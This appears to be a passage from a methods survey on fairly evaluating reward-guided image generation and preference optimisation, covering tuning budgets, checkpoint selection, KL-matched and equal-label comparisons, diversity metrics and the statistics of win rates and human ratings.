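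A fairer plan gives each method the same number of trial runs, or the same GPU-hours for trials, and lets each one vary the settings that matter most to it. With language models, this kind of tuning has closed several gaps. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with several related methods, using the best settings found for each. A large reward model, treated as the ground truth, labelled the training pairs and scored the results. On an 8-billion-parameter model, DPO won 70.5% of comparisons with the starting model, SimPO 71.6% and RPO-bwd 69.1%. Each figure had an uncertainty of 1.1 to 1.5 points, so these three are practically tied. Even after tuning, KTO reached only 65.8% and a version with a squared loss 63.3%, and both also trailed on a 70-billion-parameter model.

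A simple baseline can be just as hard to beat. In online DPO, a model repeatedly generates answers, a judge labels some pairs, and the model trains on the labels. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether choosing the pairs carefully helps. Its active method picks prompts on which the model is uncertain, then picks answer pairs with a large gap in implicit reward. With the same number of labels, this method had no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long, so it would look even worse at equal GPU-hours.

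The exception was Gemma-2B, which sometimes collapsed during harmlessness training. With one judge, random selection lowered its accuracy on standard benchmarks by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9, while active selection left it unchanged. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, so better ones may exist, and they tested no model above 7 billion parameters.

*Reward Score Matching* helps explain why methods with different names can perform alike. Lee and colleagues show that many ways of training an image generator on a reward minimise versions of the same loss, whose main part is

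‖g − (g₀ + γ(t)Ψ)‖².

Here g is the trained network's denoising direction and g₀ is the base model's. Ψ estimates the change that would raise the expected reward fastest, and γ(t) sets how strongly to apply it at step t. A further term limits how far each update moves the model.

The methods therefore differ mainly in how they estimate Ψ and how they weight the steps. Estimates that use the reward's gradient vary little between samples, but in most methods are badly biased at early, noisy steps. Trial-and-error estimates from complete images are unbiased but vary a lot, especially at late steps. Some gradient methods train an extra network to correct the bias, but Lee and colleagues found that these networks contributed almost nothing.

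This suggests testing any new training method by giving the old one the same step weights and sampling plan and seeing whether a gap remains. Lee and colleagues improved four existing methods with changes of this kind. Their most striking result is a GenEval score of 0.97 with about a fifth of the training compute of the earlier TempFlow-GRPO. They lacked the resources to rerun that baseline and read its curve off a published figure, so the fivefold difference is an estimate.

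### Choosing the final checkpoint

Training produces many checkpoints, and the rule for choosing one can decide which method wins. These made-up numbers show two methods at three points in training:

| Step | Reward, A | Held-out score, A | Reward, B | Held-out score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 500 | 1.4 | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 0.30 | 1.1 | 0.60 |

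If researchers pick the checkpoint with the highest reward, they take step 1,000 for both methods. Method A then wins easily on the reward but loses badly on the held-out score. If they pick by the held-out score instead, they take A from step 250, and A wins 0.70 to 0.60. Choosing by the optimised reward inflates the reported reward and hides a fast method's best model.

The pattern in A's columns is realistic. When Sun and colleagues trained their own reward model and optimised against it, the reward model's scores kept rising while the ground-truth judge's scores fell, so the checkpoint with the highest reward would have been one of the worst.

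A scorer used to choose the checkpoint is no longer held out, and luck tends to inflate the chosen checkpoint's score. Suppose 10 checkpoints are equally good and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest-scoring checkpoint will, on average, seem about 0.015 better than it is. With 40 checkpoints the overestimate is about 0.022, so it is larger for a method with more saved checkpoints or trial runs. Sun and colleagues avoided this by choosing on 1,024 validation prompts and reporting results on other prompts. New prompts remove this overestimate but not the judge's systematic errors, so a second judge should score the chosen checkpoint.

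Ding and Ye stopped every method at a fixed step. This prevents selective choice of checkpoints, but it favours whichever method happens to be near its peak at that step. Another option is to compare checkpoints with equal reward. Zhang and colleagues compared sample images from models with Aesthetic Scores of about 7, which shows how much damage each method did in reaching that score.

Speed is harder to compare this way, because the answer depends on the target. Lee and Ye counted how many more epochs a baseline needed than PCPO to reach a given reward:

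| Baseline and reward | Lowest target | Highest target |
|---|---|---|
| DDPO, Aesthetic Score, small batch | 125% more | 99% more |
| DDPO, Aesthetic Score, large batch | 7% more | 25% more |
| DDPO, BERTScore, small batch | 20% fewer | 24% more |
| DDPO, BERTScore, large batch | 16% more | 31% more |
| DanceGRPO on FLUX.1-dev, HPSv2.1 | 102% more | 41% more |

In the third row, PCPO is slower at the low target and faster at the high one. The paper's main table gives only the highest target for each setting and leaves out the small batches. A full curve of reward against GPU-hours would remove the need to choose a target.

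To account for noisy rewards in their human study, Lee and Ye compared PCPO at epoch 120 with two DanceGRPO checkpoints, one with a lower reward than PCPO (epoch 180) and one with a higher reward (epoch 240). People preferred PCPO both times, so a poor match in reward can't explain the result.

### Comparison at equal KL divergence

Researchers can also compare checkpoints that have moved equally far from the base model. They plot each method's score against KL divergence from the base model over the whole training run, and the method with the higher curve scores better for the same amount of change. This helps to distinguish a better method from one that only moves the model further.

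Plotting score against KL divergence can lead to a different conclusion from plotting it against GPU-hours. When Lee and colleagues redesigned TempFlow-GRPO, Aesthetic Score rose faster per GPU-hour but was about the same as before at a given KL divergence, so the redesign saved compute without improving the trade-off between score and divergence. Since Aesthetic Score was also the reward, a held-out score on the vertical axis would have been more informative.

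KL divergence has several limits as a common scale. Some methods don't have one: Lee and colleagues had to use a different measure of drift for VGG-Flow, because its KL divergence is undefined. For other methods, the value depends on how much noise the sampler adds. Lee and Ye calculate the KL divergence at one step of a flow-matching model as

(Δt/2) × (σ(1 − t)/(2t) + 1/σ)² × ‖u − u₀‖²,

where Δt is the step length, σ the noise level, and u and u₀ the velocities that the trained and base networks predict. Halfway through denoising, at t = 0.5, DanceGRPO's usual noise level is 0.3 and that of Flow-GRPO, a similar method, is 0.7. With equal step lengths, the same change in the network's prediction counts 3.8 times as much under DanceGRPO's setting.

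Comparing a trained generator's KL divergence with the best-of-N value, log N − (N − 1)/N, can also make training look more drastic than it is. Researchers usually add up the trained generator's KL divergence over all the denoising steps because they can't compute it for finished images. That sum is at least as large as the KL divergence between the finished images, and it can be larger if training changes the denoising paths more than the finished images. For best-of-N, the two are equal because selection depends only on the finished image.

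Even a perfect measurement of KL would show only how far a model had moved, not whether the change was good. Equal KL is therefore most useful for comparing similar training methods that use the same sampler.

### When a reward model brings in extra labels

Lee and Ye argue that no comparison between DPO and reinforcement learning is entirely fair, because DPO uses no separate reward model. If researchers allow only PickScore as the reward, reinforcement learning can't combine several sources and uses human labels only through PickScore, while DPO trains on them directly. If they allow any reward, reinforcement learning indirectly uses many more labels than DPO. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward were together trained on about 1.5 million human choices, while Pick-a-Pic v2 has about 900,000 pairs. Reinforcement learning would also have an advantage whenever one of those scorers judged the results.

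Lee and Ye used PickScore alone, which they consider a handicap for their method. They are right that neither rule suits every purpose, but an experiment can hold the labels fixed. Sun and colleagues did this with their ground-truth judge in place of human annotators. Online RPO-bwd, a form of reinforcement learning, used either the judge itself or a reward model trained on the same comparisons that DPO received. These are the win rates against the starting model:

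| Training method | Source of the signal | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Labelled comparisons | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Online RPO-bwd | Reward model trained on those comparisons | 57.3% | 52.9% |
| Online RPO-bwd | The judge itself | 78.6% | 85.7% |

Which method wins depends on access to labels. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the same algorithm loses to DPO by 13 points when it has only DPO's labels, but wins by 8 when it can query the judge about every new answer. Sun and colleagues trained their reward model in a basic way, so a better one might narrow the 13-point gap. The experiment therefore compares whole systems, including the reward model, but someone with a fixed set of labels also has to choose between whole systems.

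Papers can report two comparisons. An equal-labels comparison trains the reward model and DPO on the same preference labels to show which approach makes better use of them. An open-access comparison lets each side use whatever is publicly available to show which approach currently produces the better model, and the paper lists every source of human labels behind each model. In both cases, the final judge should be independent of all those sources.

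A reward model can also label new pairs for DPO, which gives DPO some of the same extra information. In the table above, the judge had already labelled DPO's pairs, and DPO still trailed RPO-bwd with direct access by 8 points. That gap may come from the algorithm, from fresh answers during training or from more calls to the judge, so papers should also report the number of calls.

### When does training pay for itself?

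If training and best-of-N give equal quality, training becomes cheaper after

training cost / extra search cost per image

images, which is the break-even volume. Suppose training takes 500 GPU-hours, or 1.8 million GPU-seconds, and an ordinary image takes 5. Best-of-16 draws 15 extra images, which adds 75 GPU-seconds if scoring takes almost no time. Training then pays after 1,800,000/75 = 24,000 images.

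The condition of equal quality matters a great deal. To find the right N, researchers can plot a best-of-N curve under a held-out judge and see where the trained model's score falls on it:

| Trained model is as good as | Extra search cost per image | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 15 s | 120,000 images |
| Best-of-16 | 75 s | 24,000 images |
| Best-of-64 | 315 s | about 5,700 images |

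Using the optimised reward for this comparison could make an over-optimised model seem to match best-of-64 when it is no better than best-of-4. The break-even volume would then look 21 times too small.

The training compute should include failed runs and tuning. Twenty trial runs of 500 GPU-hours each, plus the final run, raise the break-even volume from 24,000 to 504,000 images. A new base model or reward usually means training again, while best-of-N works with either immediately. But training can take much less compute than in this example. If each of TreeGRPO's epochs was one iteration, its run on eight GPUs took about 40 GPU-hours.

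Sometimes no volume is large enough, because the better option depends on how many outputs the user draws. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems with GRPO, using the share of tests passed as the reward. They measured how often at least one of k answers passed all the tests, which equals the success rate of best-of-k when the tests are used to select the answer.

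| Test set | Model | 1 answer | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Base | 21.1% | 54.1% |
| | Trained | 25.7% | 51.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | Base | 21.1% | 51.0% |
| | Trained | 26.8% | 49.3% |

Training helps when a user wants a single answer, but a user who can draw 128 answers and test them all will solve more problems with the base model, which needs no further training. Bagirov and colleagues found that training had made the model's answers more confident and less varied, so extra attempts added less. Their own method optimizes the best of k answers instead of the average answer, and it beat the baselines by up to 3.7 percentage points on the best-of-k measure.

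The training baseline also has to be good. Rewarding only answers that passed every test lowered the trained model's single-answer success rate on CodeContests to 9.2%, less than half the base model's. Comparing search with this version would have made search look better than training even for a single answer.

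## What do quality and diversity measures show that reward scores miss?

An average of individual reward scores doesn't measure repetition, so a model that draws the same cat every time can score as high as one that draws a hundred different cats.

Maximising the average reward can cause the repetition. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) prove that if a model is trained only to maximise expected reward, the optimum is to put all its probability on the single highest-scoring output. Expected reward is an average weighted by probability, so moving probability from any other output to the top one always raises it. They call this reward hacking, but it would happen even with a perfect reward model. The proof assumes a model that can represent any distribution, so real networks may not collapse completely.

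### Distance between outputs

The usual measure of variety is the mean pairwise distance. For n images it is

D = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where the sum runs over all pairs and d is the distance between two images. LPIPS, one common choice for d, compares a vision network's responses at matching positions in the two images, so it depends heavily on texture and layout. DreamSim compares one list of features per image, and those features learned from human judgements of similarity. Identical images have a distance of 0 on both.

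In this made-up example, a model draws four images for one prompt before and after reward training:

| | Four rewards | Mean reward | Six pairwise distances | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.60 |
| After | 1.2, 1.3, 1.3, 1.4 | 1.30 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.30 |

After training, the mean reward is 0.5 higher, but the mean distance between images has halved because three of the four are near-copies. This is an improvement for someone who wants one good picture, but someone who wants four options gets only two distinct images.

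Mean pairwise distance doesn't measure quality, so images with varied artifacts can score well. It can also misrepresent variety. Suppose ten images form two groups of five identical pictures, with a distance of 1 between the groups. This set contains only two distinct pictures, but its mean distance is 0.56, higher than the 0.50 for ten different images that are all 0.5 apart.

The Vendi score handles this case better. It starts from a table of similarities between all n images, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. Dividing the table by n and taking its eigenvalues e₁, …, eₙ gives

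Vendi = exp(−Σ eᵢ log eᵢ),

which works as an effective number of different images. If similarity is 1 minus distance, the score is 2 for the two groups and 5.3 for the ten different images. It still depends on the choice of similarity, and it ignores quality. It also can't exceed n, so scores are comparable only between sets of the same size.

### One prompt or many

A model can lose variety in two ways. It may draw nearly the same cat for every cat prompt, or put every animal in front of the same background. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) gives examples of the first kind, in which models fine-tuned on HPSv2 repeat the same breeds, poses and backgrounds.

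Averaging the distance over all pairs of images can hide a loss of diversity within each prompt. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, generated 32 images per prompt and averaged this way. With 45 animal prompts, there are 1,440 images and about a million pairs, but only 2% of the pairs share a prompt. If all 32 images for each animal became identical while different animals stayed as far apart as before, a mean distance of 0.75 would fall by less than 0.02.

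Kang and colleagues' method, SQDF, lowered the mean DreamSim distance between Stable Diffusion 1.5's images from 0.75 to 0.58. Almost all of the drop must come from pictures of different animals becoming more alike. They also show sets of images for single prompts, and SQDF's look more varied than those of earlier methods, but they don't report a separate measure of variety within a prompt.

*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports LPIPS both over all samples and over samples from the same prompt. Any paper that draws several images per prompt can do this without generating more images.

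### Comparing whole sets of images

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares generated images with a reference set. A classifier called Inception turns each image into a list of features, and FID compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the two sets:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)).

Lower is better. Losing variety changes the covariance, so FID can detect it, but the same number also reflects any change in the average image. With one feature, the formula becomes

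(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²,

where m is the mean and s the standard deviation. Let the reference have m = 0 and s = 1. A model with the right mean but a standard deviation of only 0.2 has an FID of 0.64. A model that keeps the full spread but shifts the mean by 1 has an FID of 1.00, so it looks worse. Yet shifting the average image is often the purpose of reward guidance.

Jena and colleagues propose a spectral distance that ignores such shifts. It compares only the eigenvalues of the two covariance matrices, which describe how widely the features spread but not where they lie. The shifted model would get a perfect 0, but so would a model that generated equally varied pictures of the wrong thing, so the measure must be read alongside a quality score.

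Precision and recall measure quality and diversity separately. Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to the reference set in feature space, and recall is the share of reference images that lie close to the generated set. A model that makes a few excellent images over and over has high precision and low recall.

The Inception Score uses the same classifier but no reference images:

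IS = exp(E[KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y))]).

Here p(y|x) is the classifier's prediction for one image and p(y) is the average prediction over all images. The score is high when individual predictions are confident and together cover many classes. With 1,000 classes, a generator that only repeated one perfect image of each class would get the maximum score of 1,000, so the Inception Score can't detect a loss of variety within a class.

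### The ImageNet experiment

Ma and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with SiT-XL, a diffusion model that generates images of a given ImageNet class. For each image, they tried up to 256 starting noises and kept the result that a classifier scored highest for the requested class. They tested two classifiers, one built on CLIP and the other on DINO, which is also a vision network. They measured each setting on 50,000 selected images.

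The Inception Score kept rising as the search grew, but FID began to worsen after a certain point. Precision rose while recall fell, so individual images were better but together they covered less of the reference set.

Best-of-N can reduce variety, even though it leaves the generator unchanged, because it makes each choice separately. If a classifier scores close-up, front-facing dogs highest, every search for a dog will tend to return that kind of image, and no step checks how many the set already contains. The rising Inception Score is weak evidence of quality because both the selection and the score depend on a classifier's confidence.

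Ma and colleagues reduced the loss of variety by searching only near the original starting noise. When they allowed larger steps, the loss returned, and FID began to rise after about 1,000 network runs.

Another experiment applied selection to the set as a whole. It started from 1,024 random images, then repeatedly generated candidate batches and added the one that gave the lowest FID. This improved FID substantially, but because FID was the score being optimised, the result shows only that selection can work on whole sets.

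Their text-to-image tests on DrawBench produced only one image per prompt, so they couldn't show whether images for the same prompt became less varied. Gemini's originality grades rose in those tests, from 67.6 to 75.4 after 64 rounds of search. But Gemini graded each image separately, so a model could score well by repeating one original idea.

### Comparing methods at equal reward

Most methods lose variety as they raise the reward, so a single pair of reward and diversity scores per method often can't show which method is better. Kang and colleagues' own test of SQDF's components is an example. The components include a replay buffer, which stores earlier samples for the model to train on again, and a consistency model, which predicts the finished image in one step.

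| Version | Aesthetic Score (optimised) | DreamSim distance |
|---|---|---|
| Without the consistency model | 7.10 | 0.62 |
| Full SQDF | 7.87 | 0.58 |
| Without the buffer | 8.06 | 0.56 |

The paper concludes that the buffer preserves diversity, but removing it may just have let the model optimise the reward further, since the three rows lie almost on a straight line when diversity is plotted against reward. If full SQDF also had a distance of about 0.56 when its reward reached 8.06, the buffer would make no difference to the trade-off between reward and diversity.

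Researchers plot diversity against reward for each method at several checkpoints or penalty strengths, then compare the methods' diversity at the same reward. Otherwise, a method could look more diverse only because it has barely changed the model.

Jena and colleagues drew such curves in 2024 for models trained with DRaFT, which backpropagates the reward's gradient into the generator. They compared three ways to limit the loss of variety:

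- a KL penalty during training, at eight strengths;
- scaling down the learned change in the weights when generating;
- Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), their own method, which relies on the base model in early denoising steps and the trained model in late ones.

They generated 50 images for each of 40 prompts and compared them with the base model's images. AIG had the best trade-off. Scaling the weights was competitive on FID but had low recall and a larger spectral distance, especially on SDXL, so reporting only FID would have made it look better than it was. In a study with 36 people and over 1,500 votes, AIG beat plain DRaFT on both variety and quality, but the study didn't compare AIG with the KL penalty or weight scaling. The curves also leave out compute. AIG averages the predictions of two networks, so it needs two passes at any step where both contribute.

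Kang and colleagues drew two kinds of curve, the first of which follows each method through six checkpoints. As Aesthetic Score rose, variety fell sharply under DRaFT and ReFL, a similar method. DDPO also lost variety quickly and never reached a comparable reward. With HPSv2 as the reward, SQDF had the most variety at equal reward. The second kind of curve varies the KL penalty, and SQDF had the best trade-off on most measures. But each of these curves has only three points, and DRaFT's strongest penalty was only a third larger than its weakest, so a wider range might have shown a better trade-off.

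Some tables contain a match by luck. These results are from Lee and colleagues' work on DAV, which alternates between searching for good images and training on them:

| Method | Aesthetic Score (optimised) | ImageReward | LPIPS distance, all samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| DAS | 7.22 | 1.07 | 0.65 |
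| DAV with a KL penalty | 6.99 | 1.13 | 0.58 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

DRaFT and DAS have the same reward, but DRaFT has lost 0.19 of the distance and DAS has lost none. DAS also uses more compute per image because it searches while it generates. DAV beats DRaFT on all three scores, so we don't need a curve to compare them. The two versions of DAV are harder to compare because one has a higher reward and the other has more variety.

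*Reward Score Matching* (Lee et al.) plots DreamSim distance against HPSv2.1 to check that its faster training methods hadn't sacrificed variety for speed. In all three settings, the new methods' curves were no worse than the old ones'. The paper has no such curve for its GenEval result. CLIPScore rose from 0.289 to 0.316 in that test and PickScore fell from 22.67 to 22.28, but neither measures variety.

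The tests also suggest that drift from the base model is a poor measure of variety. The full version of VGG-Flow, one of the older methods, had a slightly better trade-off between reward and drift than a version without its extra network. But the two were about equal in variety, as measured by DreamSim distance, and the simpler version was if anything slightly ahead.

All these curves would be more informative with a held-out judge's score on the reward axis.

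### Matching the number of outputs

Best-of-N returns one image per run, so a single run has no variety to measure. Resampling methods can return their whole group, but its members may all descend from one candidate. Suppose four images from one run share an ancestor and are 0.2 apart on average, while four images from separate runs of the same method are 0.6 apart on average. The second set is more varied, but it takes four times the compute.

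A fair comparison fixes both the number of images returned per prompt and the total compute used to produce them. For example, each method could return four images using the compute of 16 ordinary samples. A resampling method could run one group of 16 or four separate groups of four. Best-of-N could return the winner of each of four batches, or the top four of all 16. If rewards are normally distributed, the batch winners average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean reward of ordinary samples, and the top four average 1.20. The top four are more strongly selected, so they may also be less varied. Papers therefore need to state which rule they used.

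*Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) presents a method that requires every image in a batch to reach a minimum reward, and it plots the batch's lowest reward against its diversity. This suits a user who will look at every image. But the lowest reward also depends on batch size. If rewards are normally distributed, the lowest of four ordinary draws is on average 1.03 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 16 is 1.77 below.

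Mean pairwise distance doesn't have this problem if the average covers only pairs of different images. Including each image's distance of 0 from itself multiplies the result by (n − 1)/n, which halves it for two images but lowers it by only 3% for 32.

### How much variety should a model lose?

Reward guidance is meant to remove some variety. If some of a model's images are bad, steering should make them rarer, which is why the reward-tilted distribution is often narrower than the base model's. A method that kept all the original variety might have failed to follow the reward.

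A toy example from *Reward Score Matching* makes it possible to calculate how much should be lost. The base model's outputs are points on a plane, in three equally common groups centred at x = 3, x = 0 and x = −3. The reward is x/2 + 3. With λ = 1, the tilt multiplies each group's share by a factor proportional to exp(x/2) at its centre, and moves each group 0.5 to the right. The last row below adds a model that has kept only the best group of the tilted distribution:

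| Distribution | Share at x = 3 | Share at x = 0 | Share at x = −3 | Effective number of groups | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3.0 | 3.00 |
| Reward-tilted | 78.6% | 17.5% | 3.9% | 1.9 | 4.37 |
| Best group only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 4.75 |

The effective number of groups is the exponential of the entropy of the groups' shares. The target's tilt toward higher reward accounts for the fall from 3.0 to 1.9, but the collapsed model's further fall to 1.0 is more diversity loss than sampling the target correctly would cause. That model still has a higher average reward than a perfect sampler of the target.

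The usual training objective barely penalises this collapse. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(q‖target), where q is the trained model, and for the collapsed model this is only about 0.24. The reverse, KL(target‖q), is about 3.2, because it heavily penalises leaving out anything the target contains. DAV trains on KL(target‖q) for this reason. But each round of DAV tilts the previous round's model instead of the original one, so its target keeps getting narrower.

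For a real generator, researchers can estimate the target's variety from ordinary samples. They draw many images for one prompt from the base model, give each a weight wᵢ = exp(λr(xᵢ)), and calculate

Σ wᵢwⱼd(xᵢ, xⱼ) / Σ wᵢwⱼ

over all pairs. If the steered model's mean distance is clearly lower, it has lost more variety than the tilt explains, as one-particle guidance does even with a perfect reward. For a method with no stated λ, they can choose the λ at which the weighted average reward equals the method's own. The estimate works only for moderate tilts. If rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1, then 1,000 images carry as much information as about 370 equally weighted ones at λ = 1, but only 18 at λ = 2.

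A method that matches the target distribution may still lose diversity that users want, because the tilt includes the reward model's biases. If a reward model scores orange cats one point above black cats, a tilt of λ = 3 makes orange cats about 20 times as common relative to black ones, even when the prompt is just "a cat". Human raters can serve as a held-out judge. If they rate the base model's orange and black cats equally, the shift toward orange cats comes from an error in the reward, not a real difference in quality.

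## How large must a difference be, and what can human raters settle?

A method that wins on 53% of 500 prompts may be no better than its rival. The standard error of a win rate w over n independent prompts is

√(w(1 − w)/n),

which comes to 2.2 percentage points here. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 48.6% to 57.4%, so it includes a tie. A 53% win rate excludes a tie only with about 1,070 prompts or more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 53%, researchers need about 2,200.

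### Where the noise comes from

Results vary with the choice of prompts, the random seeds, the training run and any randomness in the judge. Generating more images for each prompt averages out variation from the seeds and the judge's random errors. It doesn't reduce variation from the choice of prompts or the training run, or correct systematic errors such as a judge's bias toward its own model family.

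Images for one prompt aren't independent, because they share the prompt's difficulty. Suppose half of the prompts are easy, with 90% of images correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct. The variance of the average over P prompts with S images each is

A/P + B/(PS),

where A is the variance between prompts (0.16 in this example) and B is the variance between images for the same prompt (0.09).

| Design | Images | Standard error |
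|---|---|---|
| 400 prompts, 1 image each | 400 | 2.5 points |
| 400 prompts, 4 images each | 1,600 | 2.1 points |
| 1,600 prompts, 1 image each | 1,600 | 1.3 points |

Someone who cares only about those 400 prompts can ignore A. The error is then 1.5 points with one image per prompt and 0.75 with four.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this second kind of error in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, where they train image generators to correct their own mistakes with a vision-language model as the critic. They scored the same checkpoints twice on 400 GenEval2 prompts, with one image per prompt. Both runs used the same seed, but small differences in rounding and batching changed the images. The difference between the two scores, which are out of 100, had a standard deviation of 1.81 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 3.35 for FLUX.2-klein. Dividing by √2 gives the error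 of a single score, about 1.3 and 2.4 points. Averaging four images per prompt halves these to 0.6 and 1.2. The true errors may be larger, because two images from the same seed can still be partly alike.

Training runs can vary even more. On FLUX.2-klein, their method, HinT, averaged 25.4 over four runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. A rival that also learns the critic's rewrite of the whole scene averaged 27.3, with a standard deviation of 3.7. The standard error of the gap is

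√(1.7²/4 + 3.7²/4) = 2.0 points,

so the rival's lead of 1.9 points is less than one standard error. An analysis by prompt makes the same lead look much more secure. Li, Chen and colleagues split the prompts into three groups, and HinT trailed by 1.4, 2.0 and 1.5 points, with standard errors of 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4. Pooling the groups gives 1.6 ± 0.7. That error bar shows whether these particular trained models differ. Only the spread between runs shows whether one training method is better than the other.

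### Pairing by prompt

Running both methods on the same prompts removes most of the noise from prompt difficulty. Let b be the share of prompts that only method A gets right, and c the share that only method B gets right. The gap is b − c, and its standard error is

√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n).

Prompts that both methods get right, or both get wrong, don't contribute to the difference. Suppose A gets 64% of 500 prompts right and B gets 60%, with 10% that only A gets right and 6% that only B gets right. The paired standard error is 1.8 points, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.5 to 7.5 points and excludes zero. If researchers ignore the pairing, the standard error is 3.1 points and the interval runs from −2 to 10. A win rate is already paired, since each comparison uses both methods' outputs for the same prompt.

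A claim that a lead grows or shrinks needs a standard error for the change itself. On Qwen-Image, another generator, HinT led the same rival by 0.8 ± 1.7 points on the prompts that the critic had rewritten least and by 4.9 ± 2.1 points on those it had rewritten most. The difference between these leads is 4.1 ± 2.7 points, which could easily be chance, although Li, Chen and colleagues conclude that the lead grows with the amount of rewriting.

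### Is 0.645 better than 0.636?

*Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* reports GenEval scores on SDXL of 0.645 for PSP and 0.636 for BFS. Each score averages three runs over 553 prompts, and neither has an error bar. The gap is about five images per run, but only approximately, because GenEval averages its task scores instead of counting every prompt equally.

Even if all 1,659 images per method were independent, the unpaired standard error of the gap would be 0.017, almost twice the gap. Pairing would reduce the standard error, but the confidence interval would exclude zero only if the two methods' results differed on no more than 3.5% of images. The methods use different samplers, so they produce different images even from the same starting noise, and their results probably differ much more often than that. The two methods are effectively tied on this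 evidence. PSP's lead of 0.056 over DSearch is more convincing. It is 3.3 standard errors if the three runs are independent, and 1.9 if three images of a prompt provide no more information than one.

The per-prompt results would be the most useful further data, because anyone could then calculate the paired interval. If the methods disagree on 20% of images, it would take about 9,500 pairs of images, or 17 runs of the benchmark, to distinguish a steady gap of 0.009 from zero. Those runs would answer the question only for GenEval's prompts, so a broader claim would also need new prompts. Human ratings of BFS's images, which Guimarães and Perona didn't collect, would show whether the object detector scored both methods fairly.

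### Large win rates from small differences

Models with almost identical average scores can still have clearly different win rates, as *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows. The paper used a method called DMPO to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on human preference pairs. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, DMPO's average PickScore was 0.2165, while four other fine-tuned models scored between 0.2106 and 0.2124. Yet DMPO won at least 64.6% of comparisons with every baseline on every test set.

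If the difference in score on each prompt is normally distributed with mean d and standard deviation s, the win rate is

Φ(d/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A mean PickScore gap of 0.0041 gives a win rate of about 64.6% if s is 0.011. So a tiny gap can produce a clear lead when scores vary little from prompt to prompt.

Win rates also depend on how many images go into each comparison. Suppose d/s is 0.3 and all the variation comes from random seeds. The win rate is 62% with one image per prompt, but 73% for the same two models if researchers average the scores of four images before comparing.

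### Small choices in the protocol

*Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (Wu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) generates five images per prompt with each method and scores only the one with the median PickScore. This keeps one lucky or unlucky image from skewing the comparison. But the median of five draws from a normal distribution has only 54% of the standard deviation of a single draw, so the 62% win rate in the last example would become about 71% under PickScore. The win rate would change less under other scorers, depending on how closely they follow PickScore.

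The median also hides occasional failures. If PickScore ranks failed images last, the median image from a model that fails 30% of the time is a failure only 16% of the time. The median is therefore a poor guide to what a user gets when generating a single image.

The guidance scale, which sets how strongly the prompt steers generation, can change which method wins. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text correctly. Their method, ThermoDPO, beat a combination of two existing methods on three of four scores at a scale of 4.5, but lost to it on three of four at 2.0.

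The choice of weights matters too. On FLUX.2-klein, HinT trailed its rival 25.4 to 27.3 when Li, Chen and colleagues averaged the weights over training, but led 26.3 to 22.4 with the final weights. A researcher who tries several such settings and reports the best one has in effect tuned the evaluation, so it is safer to choose the settings before looking at any results.

### Human ratings as a measurement

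A human study needs the same scrutiny as an automatic score. Guimarães and Perona's study and Han and colleagues' study differ in almost every respect that matters:

| | Guimarães and Perona | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 249 paid raters | One of the paper's authors |
| Prompts | 553 | 30 |
| Judgements of each item | 3 | 1 |
| Task | Judge one image: does it match the prompt? | Compare two images on text accuracy and on visual quality |
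| Agreement | All three raters agreed on 80.3% of images | Impossible to measure with one rater |

Guimarães and Perona also asked whether each image was of good quality. They didn't use the answers, but asked so that raters could record complaints about quality there and these would affect the first answer less. The answer buttons appeared only after a short delay, to discourage rushing. Raters saw the prompt, one image and the two questions, so they probably couldn't tell which method had made the image.

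The agreement figure gives a rough idea of the raters' reliability. If each rater makes independent mistakes at the same rate on every image, agreement of 80.3% implies that one rater is right 93% of the time and a majority of three is right almost 99% of the time. Mistakes tend to cluster on ambiguous images, so the majority is probably less reliable. High agreement also doesn't rule out a misunderstanding that all the raters share.

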